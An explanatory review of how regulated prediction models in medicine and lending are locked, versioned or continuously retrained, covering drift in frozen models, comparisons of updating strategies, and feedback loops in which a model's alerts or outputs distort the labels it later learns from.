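# Locked and continuously learning models in regulated deployment

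## Locked, versioned and continuously learning models

A regulated AI model is one that an outside authority examines, or requires its owner to examine, before anyone relies on it. Examples include software that looks for cancer on mammograms and software that banks use to score loan applicants. Training on past data sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Unlike most regulated goods, these products can continue training after they go into use. Someone therefore has to decide whether to leave the model unchanged after approval, replace it from time to time with a tested successor, or let it keep learning from the cases it processes.

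A hospital might use a model to estimate the chance that a ward patient will deteriorate in the next 24 hours. The model uses readings such as pulse, blood pressure and breathing rate, and alerts a nurse when the estimated risk reaches 20%.

The hospital could freeze the model. If a patient's readings produce a risk of 18% and no alert this year, another patient with the same readings will also get 18% in five years. The model will not change even if the hospital opens a transplant unit or starts sending patients to intensive care earlier.

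The hospital could instead replace the model once a year. Every January the vendor trains a candidate on recent records, tests it on patients whose records were not used in training, and installs it if it does at least as well as the version in use. The same readings might score 18% in December and 21% in January, but staff can find out exactly when the model changed and which version produced each score.

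The model could instead adjust itself after every patient. Suppose it is a logistic regression, a standard kind of risk model, and one of its weights, 0.30, multiplies the number of breaths per minute above 20. A patient breathing 25 times a minute gets a risk of 18% and then deteriorates. If deterioration counts as 1, the prediction was too low by 0.82. A common learning rule multiplies that error by 5, the number of breaths above 20, and by a small step size, say 0.01. It adds the result, 0.041, to the weight, which is now about 0.34. If everything else stays the same, the next patient with identical readings gets a risk of 21% and the alert goes off, although nobody decided that it should or tested the new weight first.

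### Learning is not the same as updating

The usual definition of a locked model comes from the *Proposed Regulatory Framework*, a 2019 discussion paper by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on changes to medical software that uses machine learning. A locked algorithm does not change with use and gives "the same result each time the same input is applied". The FDA's examples range from a look-up table to a complex classifier. FDA researchers were still using the 2019 wording seven years later, although it fits generative models badly because some of them give different answers to the same input even when their weights don't change.

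A manufacturer can still retrain a locked model by hand, check it and release the result as a new locked model. A model updated repeatedly in this way is a *versioned model*. It changes in distinct steps, and its maker can test each fixed version before release. A *continuously learning model* changes its parameters during use, as each new case or small batch of cases arrives. Computer scientists also call this online learning.

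The official vocabulary is inconsistent, so readers can easily misread one document by carrying over a term from another. *Learning, Potential, and Retention* (Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the FDA's laboratories, uses "adaptive AI" for versioned models and contrasts them with models that update on every sample. The FDA's glossary of digital health terms, however, lists "adaptive model" as a synonym for continual machine learning in general.

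A more useful distinction in the 2019 paper is between two stages of adaptation. *Learning* is working out how the model should change, for example by adding new cases to the training data, and *updating* is deploying the changed version. The output a patient's doctor receives can change only after the update.

The two stages can be far apart. One of the FDA's hypothetical cases is a phone app that helps dermatologists assess skin lesions. The manufacturer trains a copy of the model on images from the app's real-world use, but no dermatologist has that copy. The manufacturer tests it, finds better sensitivity and specificity, revises the labelling, tells users and only then distributes it. The deterioration model could work in the same way, with a candidate version training on every patient's outcome overnight while the version on the wards stayed fixed all year. The wards would be using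 a versioned model, though people might well describe the system as "always learning", and the vendor would have a year to catch a bad change before it reached a patient.

### Four questions that place a system

Because the labels are unreliable, it is better to ask what may change in any given system, how often, whether a person approves the change, and whether all sites get the same change.

Changes to a model can be small or large. A hospital might lower the alert threshold from 20% to 15% without changing any weights. A developer might retrain all the weights, add a new kind of input, or give the model a different job. The FDA sorts changes to medical software into changes to performance, inputs and intended use, and one of its examples shows how a change meant to improve performance can lead to a change in intended use. An intensive care alarm reads heart, blood pressure and oxygen signals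 and sounds when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer retrains it to improve sensitivity. Sensitivity does not improve, but the new version works just as well 15 minutes before the instability begins. Selling it as a predictor would change its intended use, and the FDA might want to review that even though the alarm's headline accuracy had not changed.

It is sometimes better to update only part of a model. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* (Jenkins, Martin and colleagues, 2021) describes a method for diseases where survival is improving, which builds the model on all the data and then resets only its baseline survival using recent patients.

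How often a model changes varies widely. EuroSCORE, which estimates the risk of heart surgery, went 13 years before its successor appeared in 2012. The developers of QRISK, a British model of cardiovascular risk, update it every year. Burgon and colleagues list common triggers for an update other than a fixed schedule: a known change in the inputs, an observed fall in performance, a large stock of new training data, or new technology.

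The more often a model updates, the less data there is to test each version. Jenkins and colleagues point out that if a model changes with every new data point, each version can be tested only on the next one. A single patient is too few to establish a model's sensitivity. They conclude that developers would have to validate the updating system as a whole and keep scoring its predictions as outcomes come in, because nobody could validate each revision.

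How often a model changes and whether a person approves each change are separate questions, though people tend to confuse them. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, a guidance document for manufacturers, uses "continuous learning" for changes that software implements automatically. It contrasts these with manual changes, where a human acts, reviews or decides at some point, and allows for a mix of the two. Under that usage, a model that released a new version every three months with no human involved would count as continuously learning. Under the definitions above it is versioned, because each release is fixed and could be tested. Asking whether a person approves each change helps establish whether anyone does test it.

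Finally, a manufacturer can send one new version to every site or different versions to different sites. The FDA calls these global and local updates. *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), a consultation draft from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), separates two kinds of local change. In customisation, the site picks settings from a range the manufacturer has already validated, so the hospital still uses something the manufacturer has tested, at least in principle. Localisation means retraining the model on the site's own data, so twenty hospitals could have up to twenty different models under one product name. IMDRF therefore wants manufacturers to be able to trace each site's version and roll it back.

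### Reading a model's performance

Most arguments about whether a change is safe depend on a few measures. Suppose the deterioration model scores 1,000 patients, of whom 50 later deteriorate.

The *threshold* is the score at which the model triggers an alert. QRISK estimates a person's risk of cardiovascular disease over ten years, and *Dynamic models to predict health outcomes* gives its cut-off as 10%. *Sensitivity* is the share of true cases that the model flags. If the 20% threshold catches 40 of the 50 patients who deteriorate, sensitivity is 80%. *Specificity* is the share of non-cases that the model does not flag. If 855 of the other 950 patients trigger no alert, specificity is 90%. The remaining 95 patients are false alarms, so nurses answer 135 alerts to find 40 patients who deteriorate.

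Lowering the threshold to 10% might catch 45 of the 50 but produce 190 false alarms. This raises sensitivity to 90% and lowers specificity to 80% without changing any of the model's weights. So a vendor who reports higher sensitivity after an update has not yet shown that the model is better.

*AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) avoids this by measuring performance across all thresholds. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen patient who deteriorates has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A model with an AUROC of 0.8 ranks four out of five such pairs correctly.

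AUROC measures only how well a model ranks patients by risk. *Calibration* is how closely its predicted probabilities match what happens. In the FDA's example, if a well-calibrated model gives each of 100 patients a 20% probability of breast cancer, about 20 of them should have it. A model can rank well and still be badly calibrated. For example, if better ward care halves the rate of deterioration at every level of predicted risk, high scorers will still fare worse than low scorers, so AUROC will hardly change. But patients with a predicted risk of 20% will now deteriorate only 10% of the time, and nurses will be answering alerts for patients at lower risk than the hospital intended.

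That is a case of *drift*, a change over time in a model's patients, inputs or outcomes. Some definitions cover only the inputs. IMDRF also counts changes in how clinicians behave and manage patients, and notes that drift can make outputs increasingly inaccurate even though the model has not changed. Retraining does not bring a model fully up to date. Jenkins and colleagues explain that if an outcome becomes steadily more common over a five-year period, a model fitted in the ordinary way to data from those five years will be calibrated to the middle of the period. It is therefore about two and a half years out of date when it is released.

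*Premarket review* is a regulator's examination of a product before its maker may sell it. American medical devices go through one of three routes: a 510(k) notification, which compares the device with one already on the market; a De Novo request, for new kinds of device of low or moderate risk; or premarket approval, the most demanding. In each case, the evidence covers a particular model and its measured performance, and a later change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness generally needs a new submission. This rule is hard to apply to a model that changes slightly after every patient. That difficulty prompted the FDA's 2019 paper, which proposed that manufacturers could have some changes authorised in advance.

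### What freezing keeps and what learning may keep

Locking a model keeps its weights as they were when the manufacturer tested it, so no unexamined behaviour can enter through changes to them. According to Burgon and colleagues, this is the usual reason for locking a model. Locking does not preserve the model's measured performance, however. If the deterioration model had a sensitivity of 80% in its trial, that figure depended on the trial's patients as well as the model, and the sensitivity may differ as the patients change.

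Continued learning may keep a model suited to its current patients. How well it does so depends partly on the balance between *plasticity*, the ability to learn from new data, and *stability*, the ability to keep what the model learned before. Burgon and colleagues argue that the right balance depends on the pattern of updates. A developer who retrains rarely, on large and varied datasets, can favour plasticity, because each dataset represents the whole intended population at that time. Favouring plasticity is dangerous when updates are frequent, because the model can over-adapt to the most recent patients and behave unpredictably. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* finds that static models cannot keep improving outcomes as patients and practice change, and that frequent updates can introduce new biases without careful evaluation.

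A continuously learning model can also give a patient whose condition is stable a different risk estimate simply because the model has changed. Jenkins and colleagues list this drawback among the reasons such models are rare in healthcare. A doctor who sees a patient's estimated risk go from 18% on Monday to 21% on Tuesday would want to know whether the patient's condition or the model had changed.

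Replacing the model every year gives a hospital some of the benefits of both locked and continuously learning models. The hospital knows which version it is running and can test each replacement, but the model still becomes outdated between releases, as any locked model does. More frequent releases keep the model better matched to current patients but leave less time and fewer cases for testing each new version.

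## How fast frozen models lose accuracy

Suppose 10% of a hospital's patients develop a complication, and a model predicts an average risk of 10%. Over a few years, better care lowers the rate to 6%. The frozen model still predicts 10% on average, so it overstates risk by about two thirds. AUROC measures only how well the model ranks patients by risk, so it may not change at all, and a hospital that monitored nothing else would then miss the error.

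Many frozen clinical models rank patients about as well after five or ten years as when they were new, but their risk estimates become less accurate over time. Some have done better, and a few have lost a good deal of their ranking ability within two years.

Nearly all the evidence is retrospective. Researchers take stored records, work out what an unchanged model would have predicted each year, and compare those predictions with the outcomes. This can show that the predictions got worse, but not that this harmed any patient. Many of the models are research models that no regulator authorised, and a commercial product might lose accuracy more slowly or more quickly. Three of the largest studies use records from the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), where about nine in ten patients are men.

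### Slow drift and sudden breaks

EuroSCORE, the heart surgery model that went 13 years without a successor, is an example of slow drift. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) summarises its record on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, the model predicted that 5.6% of patients would die in hospital, and 4.1% did. By the end, it predicted 7.6%, and 2.8% did. Predicted deaths had gone from about 1.4 times actual deaths to about 2.7 times. The patients had become older, which pushed the predictions up, while surgery and anaesthesia had improved. AUROC moved between 0.79 and 0.85 with no downward trend.

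Sharon Davis and colleagues found a milder version in VA hospitals, reported in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (2017). They trained seven models on the same 2003 admissions, using common regression and machine learning methods, then froze them and followed their performance for nine years. AUROC stayed at roughly 0.75, but as the rate of kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%, all seven models came to overpredict it. The overprediction kept growing in the regression models but stayed small and stable in the machine learning models, such as the random forest (which averages many decision trees).

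Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, measured a much more sudden loss. They used first-day data from 21,877 intensive care stays at one Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012 to predict which patients would die in the unit. In 2008 the hospital switched to a new record system, which gave every measurement a new code. Heart rate, for example, changed from item 211 to item 220045. A model that read the raw codes no longer received the inputs it had been trained on, and the AUROC of a random forest fell by as much as 0.29.

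That figure comes from a model that the researchers retrained every year on all the earlier data, so it doesn't measure the effect of freezing a model. Retraining did little at first because the old records contained none of the new codes. One type of neural network began to recover after about two years of new data, but most of the other models did not recover quickly. It helped to have experts map the old and new codes to the same clinical concept, so that both heart rate codes fed one "heart rate" input. The largest drop for the random forest was then 0.06. Performance was also steady from the first test year to the last, so a tenfold increase in training data improved it very little.

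Outside medicine, the best-known figure comes from Vela and colleagues, who tested 128 model-dataset pairs from several domains and found that 91% degraded over time. *High Time for Pathology AI* (2026), a review of AI for pathology departments, cites the result but warns that it does not estimate how many pathology tools will degrade. The percentage also does not show how much accuracy each model lost, which a regulator would most want to know.

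### Models in clinical use

More recent studies have followed models that hospitals were using. The largest examined the Care Assessment Needs score, which the VA uses to find primary care patients who are likely to be hospitalized or die within 90 days. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) applied the score's original coefficients to the records of 7.2 million veterans from 2016 to 2021. AUROC was stable, but the average prediction was 3.7% in both the first and last years, while the actual rate of hospital stays and deaths fell from 3.8% to 3.0%.

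Several VA programmes focus on the 10% of patients with the highest scores. The share of those patients who later had the predicted event fell from 18.3% to 14.3%, and Kolla and colleagues put the number of additional false positives at 18,288.

The top tenth contained about 48% of the true cases in both the first year and the last, so the model had not become worse at identifying them. There were fewer cases to find, so a group of fixed size had to contain more false positives. Recalibrating the score would not have helped, because lowering everyone's predicted risk leaves the same people in the top tenth.

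Kolla and colleagues found no significant drift in any measure over the first three years, and they linked the later loss to the pandemic. But the pandemic may not fully explain it, because the biggest fall in the event rate, from 3.9% to 3.1%, came in the 90-day period that ended in March 2020, and most of that period was over before the first American lockdowns.

*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) found faster losses. The study covers four systems in one large healthcare organisation over 18 to 24 months, with weights and thresholds unchanged. Besides AUROC, it reports the *calibration slope*. A slope of 1 means the predictions are spread as widely as they should be, and a slope below 1 means they are too extreme, with the high risks too high and the low risks too low.

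| System | AUROC before deployment | AUROC after month six | Slope before deployment | Slope after month six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: deterioration on wards | 0.82 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| B: sepsis | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| C: outpatient diagnosis | 0.84 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.85 |
| D: outcome risk from CT and MR scans | 0.86 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.89 |

In systems A and B, calibration worsened before AUROC did. After six months, their AUROC had fallen by only 0.01, but their calibration slopes had fallen to 0.88 and 0.86. System D, the imaging system, had the largest drop in AUROC and the smallest drop in calibration slope, so calibration isn't always the better early warning. System C's performance declined only slightly. Across the four systems, loss of calibration was more closely associated with missing and late inputs than with changes in patient demographics.

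These numbers have several limitations. The study has one author and anonymises the systems, so readers cannot match them to products. The starting figures come from tests before deployment, so part of the early fall may be the ordinary gap between test data and practice rather than ageing. Staff also acted on some of the outputs. If a nurse responds to a warning and prevents the patient from deteriorating, the correct prediction is recorded as a mistake.

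Other frozen models have lasted better. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024) studied models for kidney injury, sepsis and delirium in different hospitals. AUROC did not change significantly over the years. Calibration appeared to shift for delirium and sepsis, but the models were as useful as before when the researchers weighed the benefit of true alerts against the harm of false ones. A shift in predicted risk matters most when it moves patients across the threshold for action.

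### Imaging products

There is less evidence for imaging devices, and much of it concerns abrupt changes. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) evaluated Google's mammography system in Britain's National Health Service. On 115,973 past mammograms, the system was more sensitive than the first human reader. The researchers then ran it live at 12 sites, without letting it affect care, and found that the data had shifted enough to require recalibrating the threshold. This problem was present at installation, so the model's age did not cause it.

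Changes to the scanners can have similar effects. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (2026) mentions a software change on mammography machines that led to a large increase in recalls. In breast ultrasound, *The impact of updated imaging software* (2025) found that some models generalised well to new imaging software and others poorly.

In *State of the AI*, Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026) describe monitoring 17 imaging algorithms at the Mayo Clinic, which had built them itself. Many of the faults they found had little to do with accuracy. Two algorithms stopped running because images no longer reached them, in one case after the description of a scan series changed. Cook and colleagues also say that few, if any, articles describe practical experience of monitoring radiology algorithms, so it is not yet possible to give a typical yearly rate of accuracy loss for authorised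 imaging devices.

### Frozen and updated models on the same patients

To show that an updated model would have done better than a frozen one, researchers have to run both on the same later patients. A drop in the frozen model's accuracy alone does not show this.

Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021), in *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, compared ways of updating a model that predicts death within a year of a lung transplant. They fitted the model to patients from 2007 to 2009, then simulated its use on the 10,948 transplants of 2010 to 2015 under several updating rules. Mortality fell from 17.8% in the first period to 13.2% in the second. Without updates, the model had an AUROC of 0.603, which is poor, and a calibration slope of 0.79.

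Refitting the whole model every quarter, using only that quarter's patients, lowered the AUROC to 0.570 and the slope to 0.02, so a high prediction was almost uninformative. This happened because an average quarter had only 456 patients and 60 deaths, or four deaths for each of the model's 15 parameters.

Adjusting only the regression model's intercept, which moves everyone's predicted risk up or down together, worked much better. With quarterly adjustments, AUROC was 0.605, and the Brier score (the average squared error of the predictions, so lower is better) improved from 0.118 to 0.113. Refitting the whole model on the latest two years of patients reached the same Brier score but never beat the simpler corrections. Schnellinger and colleagues conclude that updating helps, but their results also show that a bad updating rule can be worse than not updating at all.

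*Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* reports a similar result for hospitalised COVID-19 patients. Different ways of updating the models produced similar AUROCs, and all of them improved calibration, cutting the average gap between predicted and observed risk by about ten percentage points compared with the original model. Correcting the intercept alone again did almost as well as a fuller recalibration.

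The longest of these comparisons covers ten years. In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) trained random forests on VA operations from 2013 to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. They tested the frozen models on 1,567,321 operations from 2014 to 2023, alongside copies that they recalibrated whenever monitoring software detected worsening calibration. The mortality model needed two updates, the pneumonia model four and the readmission model six.

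Updating kept the mortality and pneumonia models calibrated but did not restore their accuracy, meaning the share of patients they classified correctly. It restored both calibration and accuracy in the readmission model, but it also lowered that model's sensitivity below its starting level, while the frozen model's sensitivity had risen over the years. This is probably because the threshold was fixed at 8.8%. As readmissions became rarer, the frozen model overstated risk, so more patients crossed the threshold and the model caught more true cases but also raised more false alarms. Updating corrected the probabilities and so reversed this effect. A hospital that mainly wanted to avoid missing readmissions might reasonably have preferred the frozen model.

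The benefits of updating were also uneven. In the pneumonia model, updating improved calibration more for men, who made up about 91% of cases, than for women. In later years, calibration differed more between the sexes in the updated model than in the frozen one. For readmission, however, updating brought the gap in accuracy between men and women back to near its original size.

It may be best to update a model only when there is evidence of a problem. *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models* describes another of Davis's studies, which compared three models for predicting kidney injury after cardiac catheterisation: the original, one retrained every year, and one updated in response to monitoring. Over six years, the monitored model needed one retraining and two recalibrations and had the best calibration, while the original overpredicted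 risk. However, *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* reviews earlier comparisons and finds that the best method depends on factors such as the amount of new data and how common the outcome is.

*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared two fixed versions of Transpara, an authorised commercial product that scores mammograms from 1 to 10. Both versions scored the same 117,709 examinations from Norway's screening programme. AUROC was 0.908 for the older version and 0.928 for the newer. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%.

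The newer version made no such progress on interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. The older version gave 90 of these 200 cases the top score and the newer version gave 89, with 23 cases moving into the top category and 24 moving out. The newer version also gave the top score to 31.4% of the women whom radiologists had recalled unnecessarily, compared with 25.2% for the older version. The comparison measures what a clinic gives up by keeping the older version, but not whether that version was becoming less accurate, because all the images date from 2009 to 2018.

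## Learning from outcomes the model has already changed

Most comparisons of frozen and updated models use records of patients the model never affected. Once a hospital acts on a model's alerts, the next batch of training data includes patients who stayed well because of an alert. Their outcomes look the same as those of patients who were never in danger.

Suppose a hospital's model alerts staff when it estimates a patient's risk of deteriorating at 30% or more. It flags 160 ward patients with similar readings. Without treatment, 80 of them would deteriorate, so the model correctly estimates their risk at 50%. Staff respond to the alerts and treat the patients, and only 40 deteriorate. The vendor then retrains the model on these records, in which 25% of the patients deteriorated, and the new version estimates the risk for such patients at 25%. That is below the threshold, so the next 160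 patients trigger no alert and get no early treatment, and 80 of them deteriorate.

This is a *feedback loop*, in which a model's outputs alter the data it later learns from. The 50% prediction led to treatment, so there were 40 cases instead of 80. The hospital recorded these outcomes as labels, the answers that training treats as correct, and after training on them the model predicted 25%. Nobody entered false data, and the treatment is as effective as before.

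Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2021), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, trace the bias to a second causal path. Before deployment, a patient's readings were linked to the outcome only through the illness and the usual care. After deployment, the same readings also trigger an alert, which changes the care and so the outcome, and ordinary retraining does not separate the two paths.

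### Why more data does not help

The 25% figure is the risk for patients whom the hospital treats because of an alert. A nurse deciding whether to act needs to know the risk if nobody does, which is twice as high. Collecting more data would make the vendor more certain of the 25% figure without correcting it. The margin of error is about seven percentage points with 160 patients and less than one point with 16,000.

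Developers cannot detect the mistake from the outcomes alone either. A rate of 25% is equally consistent with an untreated risk of 50% and a treatment that halves it, or an untreated risk of 25% and a useless treatment. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) defines *f* as the risk when no score is in use and *g* as the risk when a score guides care. A developer wants to estimate *f*, but every record made after deployment comes from *g*. An accurate, useful score makes the two differ more, so careless retraining can harm a good model more than a mediocre one.

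Medicine had a version of this problem before anyone deployed a model. *A Review of Challenges and Opportunities in Machine Learning for Health* (Ghassemi, Naumann and colleagues, 2018) describes pneumonia patients with asthma, whom hospitals treated so aggressively that fewer of them died. In a model trained on their records, asthma would appear protective. A deployed model adds to this problem by changing who gets extra care, and each update can change that again.

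In the ward example, the second version's mistake shows up in the next year's records. If the vendor retrained on that year alone, the third version would estimate the risk at 50% again and the alerts would resume. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of such effects, calls this model oscillation. Training on both years together would give an estimate of 37.5%, which would bring back the alerts but still understate the untreated risk.

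Repeated retraining can also converge on a *stable* model, meaning one that is the best fit to the data that result from its own use. Perdomo and colleagues showed in 2020 that this happens if the population reacts weakly enough to changes in the model. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) restates the condition as εβ/γ < 1. Here ε is how far the data shift when the model changes, β is how strongly the training signal depends on the data, and γ is how sharply the training error rises as the model moves away from its best setting. When the ratio is below 1, each round of retraining multiplies the remaining distance to the stable model by at most that ratio.

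A stable model may still be a bad guide to treatment. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues imagine a patient whose risk is 50% untreated and 10% with full treatment, in a clinic that gives more treatment to people with higher scores. A score of 30% leads to partial treatment, which leaves the risk at 30%. Retraining will never correct the score, because the score matches the recorded outcomes.

A simulation by Vaid and colleagues, published in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in 2023, estimated how much a model's performance suffers when interventions in intensive care succeed. After a single retraining, a model predicting death lost 9% to 39% of its specificity, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023). Sensitivity was fixed at 90% (HealthDay, *No Universally Effective Model Updating Approach Available in ICU Setting*), so the loss means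 more false alarms for the same number of deaths correctly predicted.

The contamination can also come from a different model. The mortality model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity when the researchers trained it after a kidney injury model had been in use. When they introduced both at once, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%. A vendor that trains a new model on a hospital's records could therefore inherit the effects of a competitor's product.

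### When false alarms come true

A wrong prediction can also bring about the outcome it predicted. If a model wrongly predicts that an intensive care patient will die, doctors may switch to palliative care, and the patient may then die. The patient's record then supports the prediction, and retraining on that record makes the model more likely to repeat the mistake.

Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated this with 31,269 intensive care stays at a Boston hospital, in which about 10% of patients died. When the model flagged a patient who had survived, they changed the label to death with a probability equal to the doctors' trust in the model. They then updated the model on the altered labels and tested it on unaltered ones. They started with a false positive rate of 20% and chose a new threshold after each update to keep it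 there.

With full trust, the false positive rate rose anyway. The corrupted labels counted some false alarms as correct, so a threshold that seemed to give a 20% false positive rate gave a higher rate on clean data. In a logistic regression model, AUROC stayed steady throughout.

A random forest trained on 1996–1997 data and then frozen did worse than one that the researchers updated every year on clean labels, but better than one they updated every year on corrupted labels. A hospital that does not know whether its labels are corrupted therefore cannot tell whether updating will help.

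The update method also affected how fast the false positive rate rose. The rise was fastest when the model took one small training step on the newest batch alone, which is the method closest to continuous learning, and slowest when each update also used the original training data. Refitting on the past year alone was among the worst methods, although Nestor and colleagues had found it the best way to recover after the same hospital changed its record system.

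The assumptions are harsh, and Adam and colleagues call their study a worst-case analysis. Of 1,000 such patients, 100 would die and 900 would survive. A 20% false positive rate means 180 false alarms among the 900. If every false alarm were fatal, recorded deaths would rise from 100 to 280, which a hospital would surely notice. When doctors followed the model only some of the time, the false positive rate rose more slowly.

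A second study, *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022), examines what makes the problem worse, using the intensive care data and two public datasets on income and credit risk. It defines *error amplification* as the loop in which a model's errors become labels. This definition excludes cases like the ward example, where a correct prediction prevents the outcome, so remedies for one problem may not work for the other.

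Performance depended heavily on the initial false positive rate. In the intensive care data, choosing the threshold to maximise a common accuracy score gave a rate of 19%. A stricter threshold, with a rate of 9%, gave better average performance after 2002. At an initial rate of 20%, a neural network with four hidden layers deteriorated much faster than logistic regression. At 10%, the two models showed no clear difference. The neural network was the better model when labels were clean and data plentiful, but a flexible model can also fit false labels more closely.

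The researchers also tried to find and remove the corrupted labels. On the credit data, none of the three detection methods they tested did better than chance. Discarding every new case that the model had flagged worked best on the intensive care data, but this crude rule also removes most of the hospital's recent data on its sickest patients.

Estimates based on a live system are much smaller. Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025), in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, studied CHARTwatch, which has predicted deterioration on the medical wards of St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto since 2020. They surveyed clinicians and reviewed charts for 100 consecutive alerts to see how often an alert prevented deterioration, then used the results in retraining simulations. In the scenario closest to practice, alerts saved about 10% of patients. Contamination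 lowered AUROC by less than 2% at any one retraining, but the losses added up.

At that rate, the 50% in the ward example would become 45%, and the patients would still be flagged. So an early warning system with a modest effect can probably still work after a few careless updates, while one that halves deterioration may fail after the first.

Colacci and colleagues found that removing flagged patients who did not deteriorate may help, since an alert may have saved them. But this can overcorrect. In the ward example, it would remove 120 of the 160 patients and leave only the 40 who deteriorated.

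### Models trained on their own outputs

Sometimes the model's output becomes the label. This could happen if a hospital trained a model on diagnoses that an earlier version had suggested and busy doctors had accepted.

In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2022) asked when this process is stable. In their set-up, each round adds *m* examples labelled by people and *k* labelled by the current model, and the developer retrains on everything collected so far. They illustrate the danger with photographs of health workers who could be doctors or nurses, where two thirds of the labels are "nurse". If the model always picks the more likely answer, it labels every new photograph "nurse", and the next dataset is more skewed than the last. Picking "nurse" at random two thirds of the time makes the model less accurate on these photographs but keeps the proportions the same.

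Their condition for stability is *consistent calibration*, which requires the model's outputs to reproduce a chosen statistic of the training labels, such as the share of nurses, to within an error δ, whatever those labels are. This differs from the calibration of risk estimates. If the condition holds and δ doesn't grow with the dataset, the total distortion never exceeds δ(*m* + *k*)/*m*, however many rounds there are. The limit is 2δ when the model labels half of the new examples and 5δ when it labels 80%, but there is no limit when there are no new human labels.

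The experiments mostly fitted this. In an image dataset where half the pictures were dogs, the share the model called dogs rose by only 0.8 percentage points over 90 rounds with 80% model labels, and by 0.3 points with 50%. A second dataset showed activities such as cooking, in categories where about 70% of the people were labelled female. The first model already predicted "female" 90% of the time, so δ was about 20 points and the theoretical limits were too loose to rule anything out. After 16 rounds, the model predicted "female" 97% of the time with 80% model labels and 95% with 50%.

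A small language model's results depended on how it generated text. When it sampled from likely continuations, the average number of quotation marks in a passage, a rough sign of repetitive text, rose from 0.4 to 0.6 over 13 rounds. When it searched for the single most probable continuation, the number rose from 2.5 to 5.7, more than the theory allowed. Taori and Hashimoto attribute this to that method having no calibration guarantee.

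These results suggest that a steady supply of independent human labels matters more than a slow update schedule. However, they cover only distortion in the labels, because the inputs never changed and the predictions did not affect anyone's outcome.

### Loans that the bank never made

A lender has a different problem, because the outcomes it most needs are missing. It knows every applicant's income and credit history but learns whether they repay only if it lends to them. Statisticians call outcomes recorded only for selected cases *selective labels*. They also occur in medicine when only the patients a doctor sends for a test receive a diagnosis.

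Valdrighi and colleagues give an artificial example of how badly retraining can go. Suppose 90% of loan applicants belong to one group and 10% to another, and everyone would repay. The model has a single weight, which can be zero or positive. At zero, the bank accepts everyone, which is the best setting when it has complete data. At any positive value, it accepts only the smaller group. Those borrowers all repay, so retraining pushes the weight to its maximum. The bank keeps refusing the other 90% and never gets the repayment records that would show its mistake.

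In this example the applicants do not react to the model. More data would not help, because every new record comes from the group the bank already accepts. The proof shows that the error can be as large as the model allows, but not how large it is at any actual bank.

Valdrighi and colleagues propose keeping rejected applicants in the training data, assigning each a range for the probability of repayment, and training the model for the worst case within those ranges. After one retraining, the model's distance from the one that complete data would give is at most proportional to the share of applicants rejected and the width of the ranges. In a simulated lending market, the method nearly matched retraining with every outcome known. But if a bank knows nothing about a rejected group, it must use a range of 0% to 100%, which makes the guarantee weak. The method may also never settle on one model.

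### Ways to break the loop

Updating less often is the simplest remedy, but it mainly postpones the damage, and meanwhile patients receive estimates from an ageing model. In the ward example, one update is enough to stop the alerts, whether it comes after a month or a year. The 2022 study by Adam and colleagues tested updates after every 500, 1,000 or 2,500 cases. When the developer kept all the old records, the frequency made no significant difference. When each update used only a recent window of data, frequent updates were much more harmful once the window held nothing from before deployment. The older, uncontaminated records gave protection, but drift makes those records obsolete.

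A hospital can also record what staff did after each alert. Vaid and colleagues recommend tracking how and when predictions influence decisions, since most other remedies need that information. Keeping these records takes staff time, and they are still hard to interpret, since a doctor may order a treatment because of the alert, the patient's appearance or both. Adam and colleagues suggest asking for the doctor's opinion just before and just after the prediction appears, but they think this is feasible only for a random fraction of patients.

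If the hospital treats every flagged patient, even a perfect record contains no untreated patients with the same readings. If doctors leave some untreated, they probably have a reason, such as thinking those patients are less ill. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues therefore warn against using flagged but untreated patients as a ready-made comparison group. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) reports simulations on a breast cancer dataset in which a model received the earlier prediction as an extra input. This could improve accuracy dramatically, but the result depended heavily on the rule that turned predictions into decisions.

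*Causal modelling* uses such records to estimate what would have happened without treatment. This is easy when there is one treatment with a known effect. If a trial has shown that a drug halves the risk, a developer can double the recorded 25% to get the untreated risk of 50%. On a ward, "treatment" might mean fluids, antibiotics, a transfer or closer observation, and its effect is uncertain. If the developer assumed that it cut the risk by a third, the corrected figure would be 37.5%. Ghassemi and colleagues point out that these methods need strong assumptions that data cannot verify. One common simplification is to assume that the underlying risks have not drifted, which would leave little reason to update the model.

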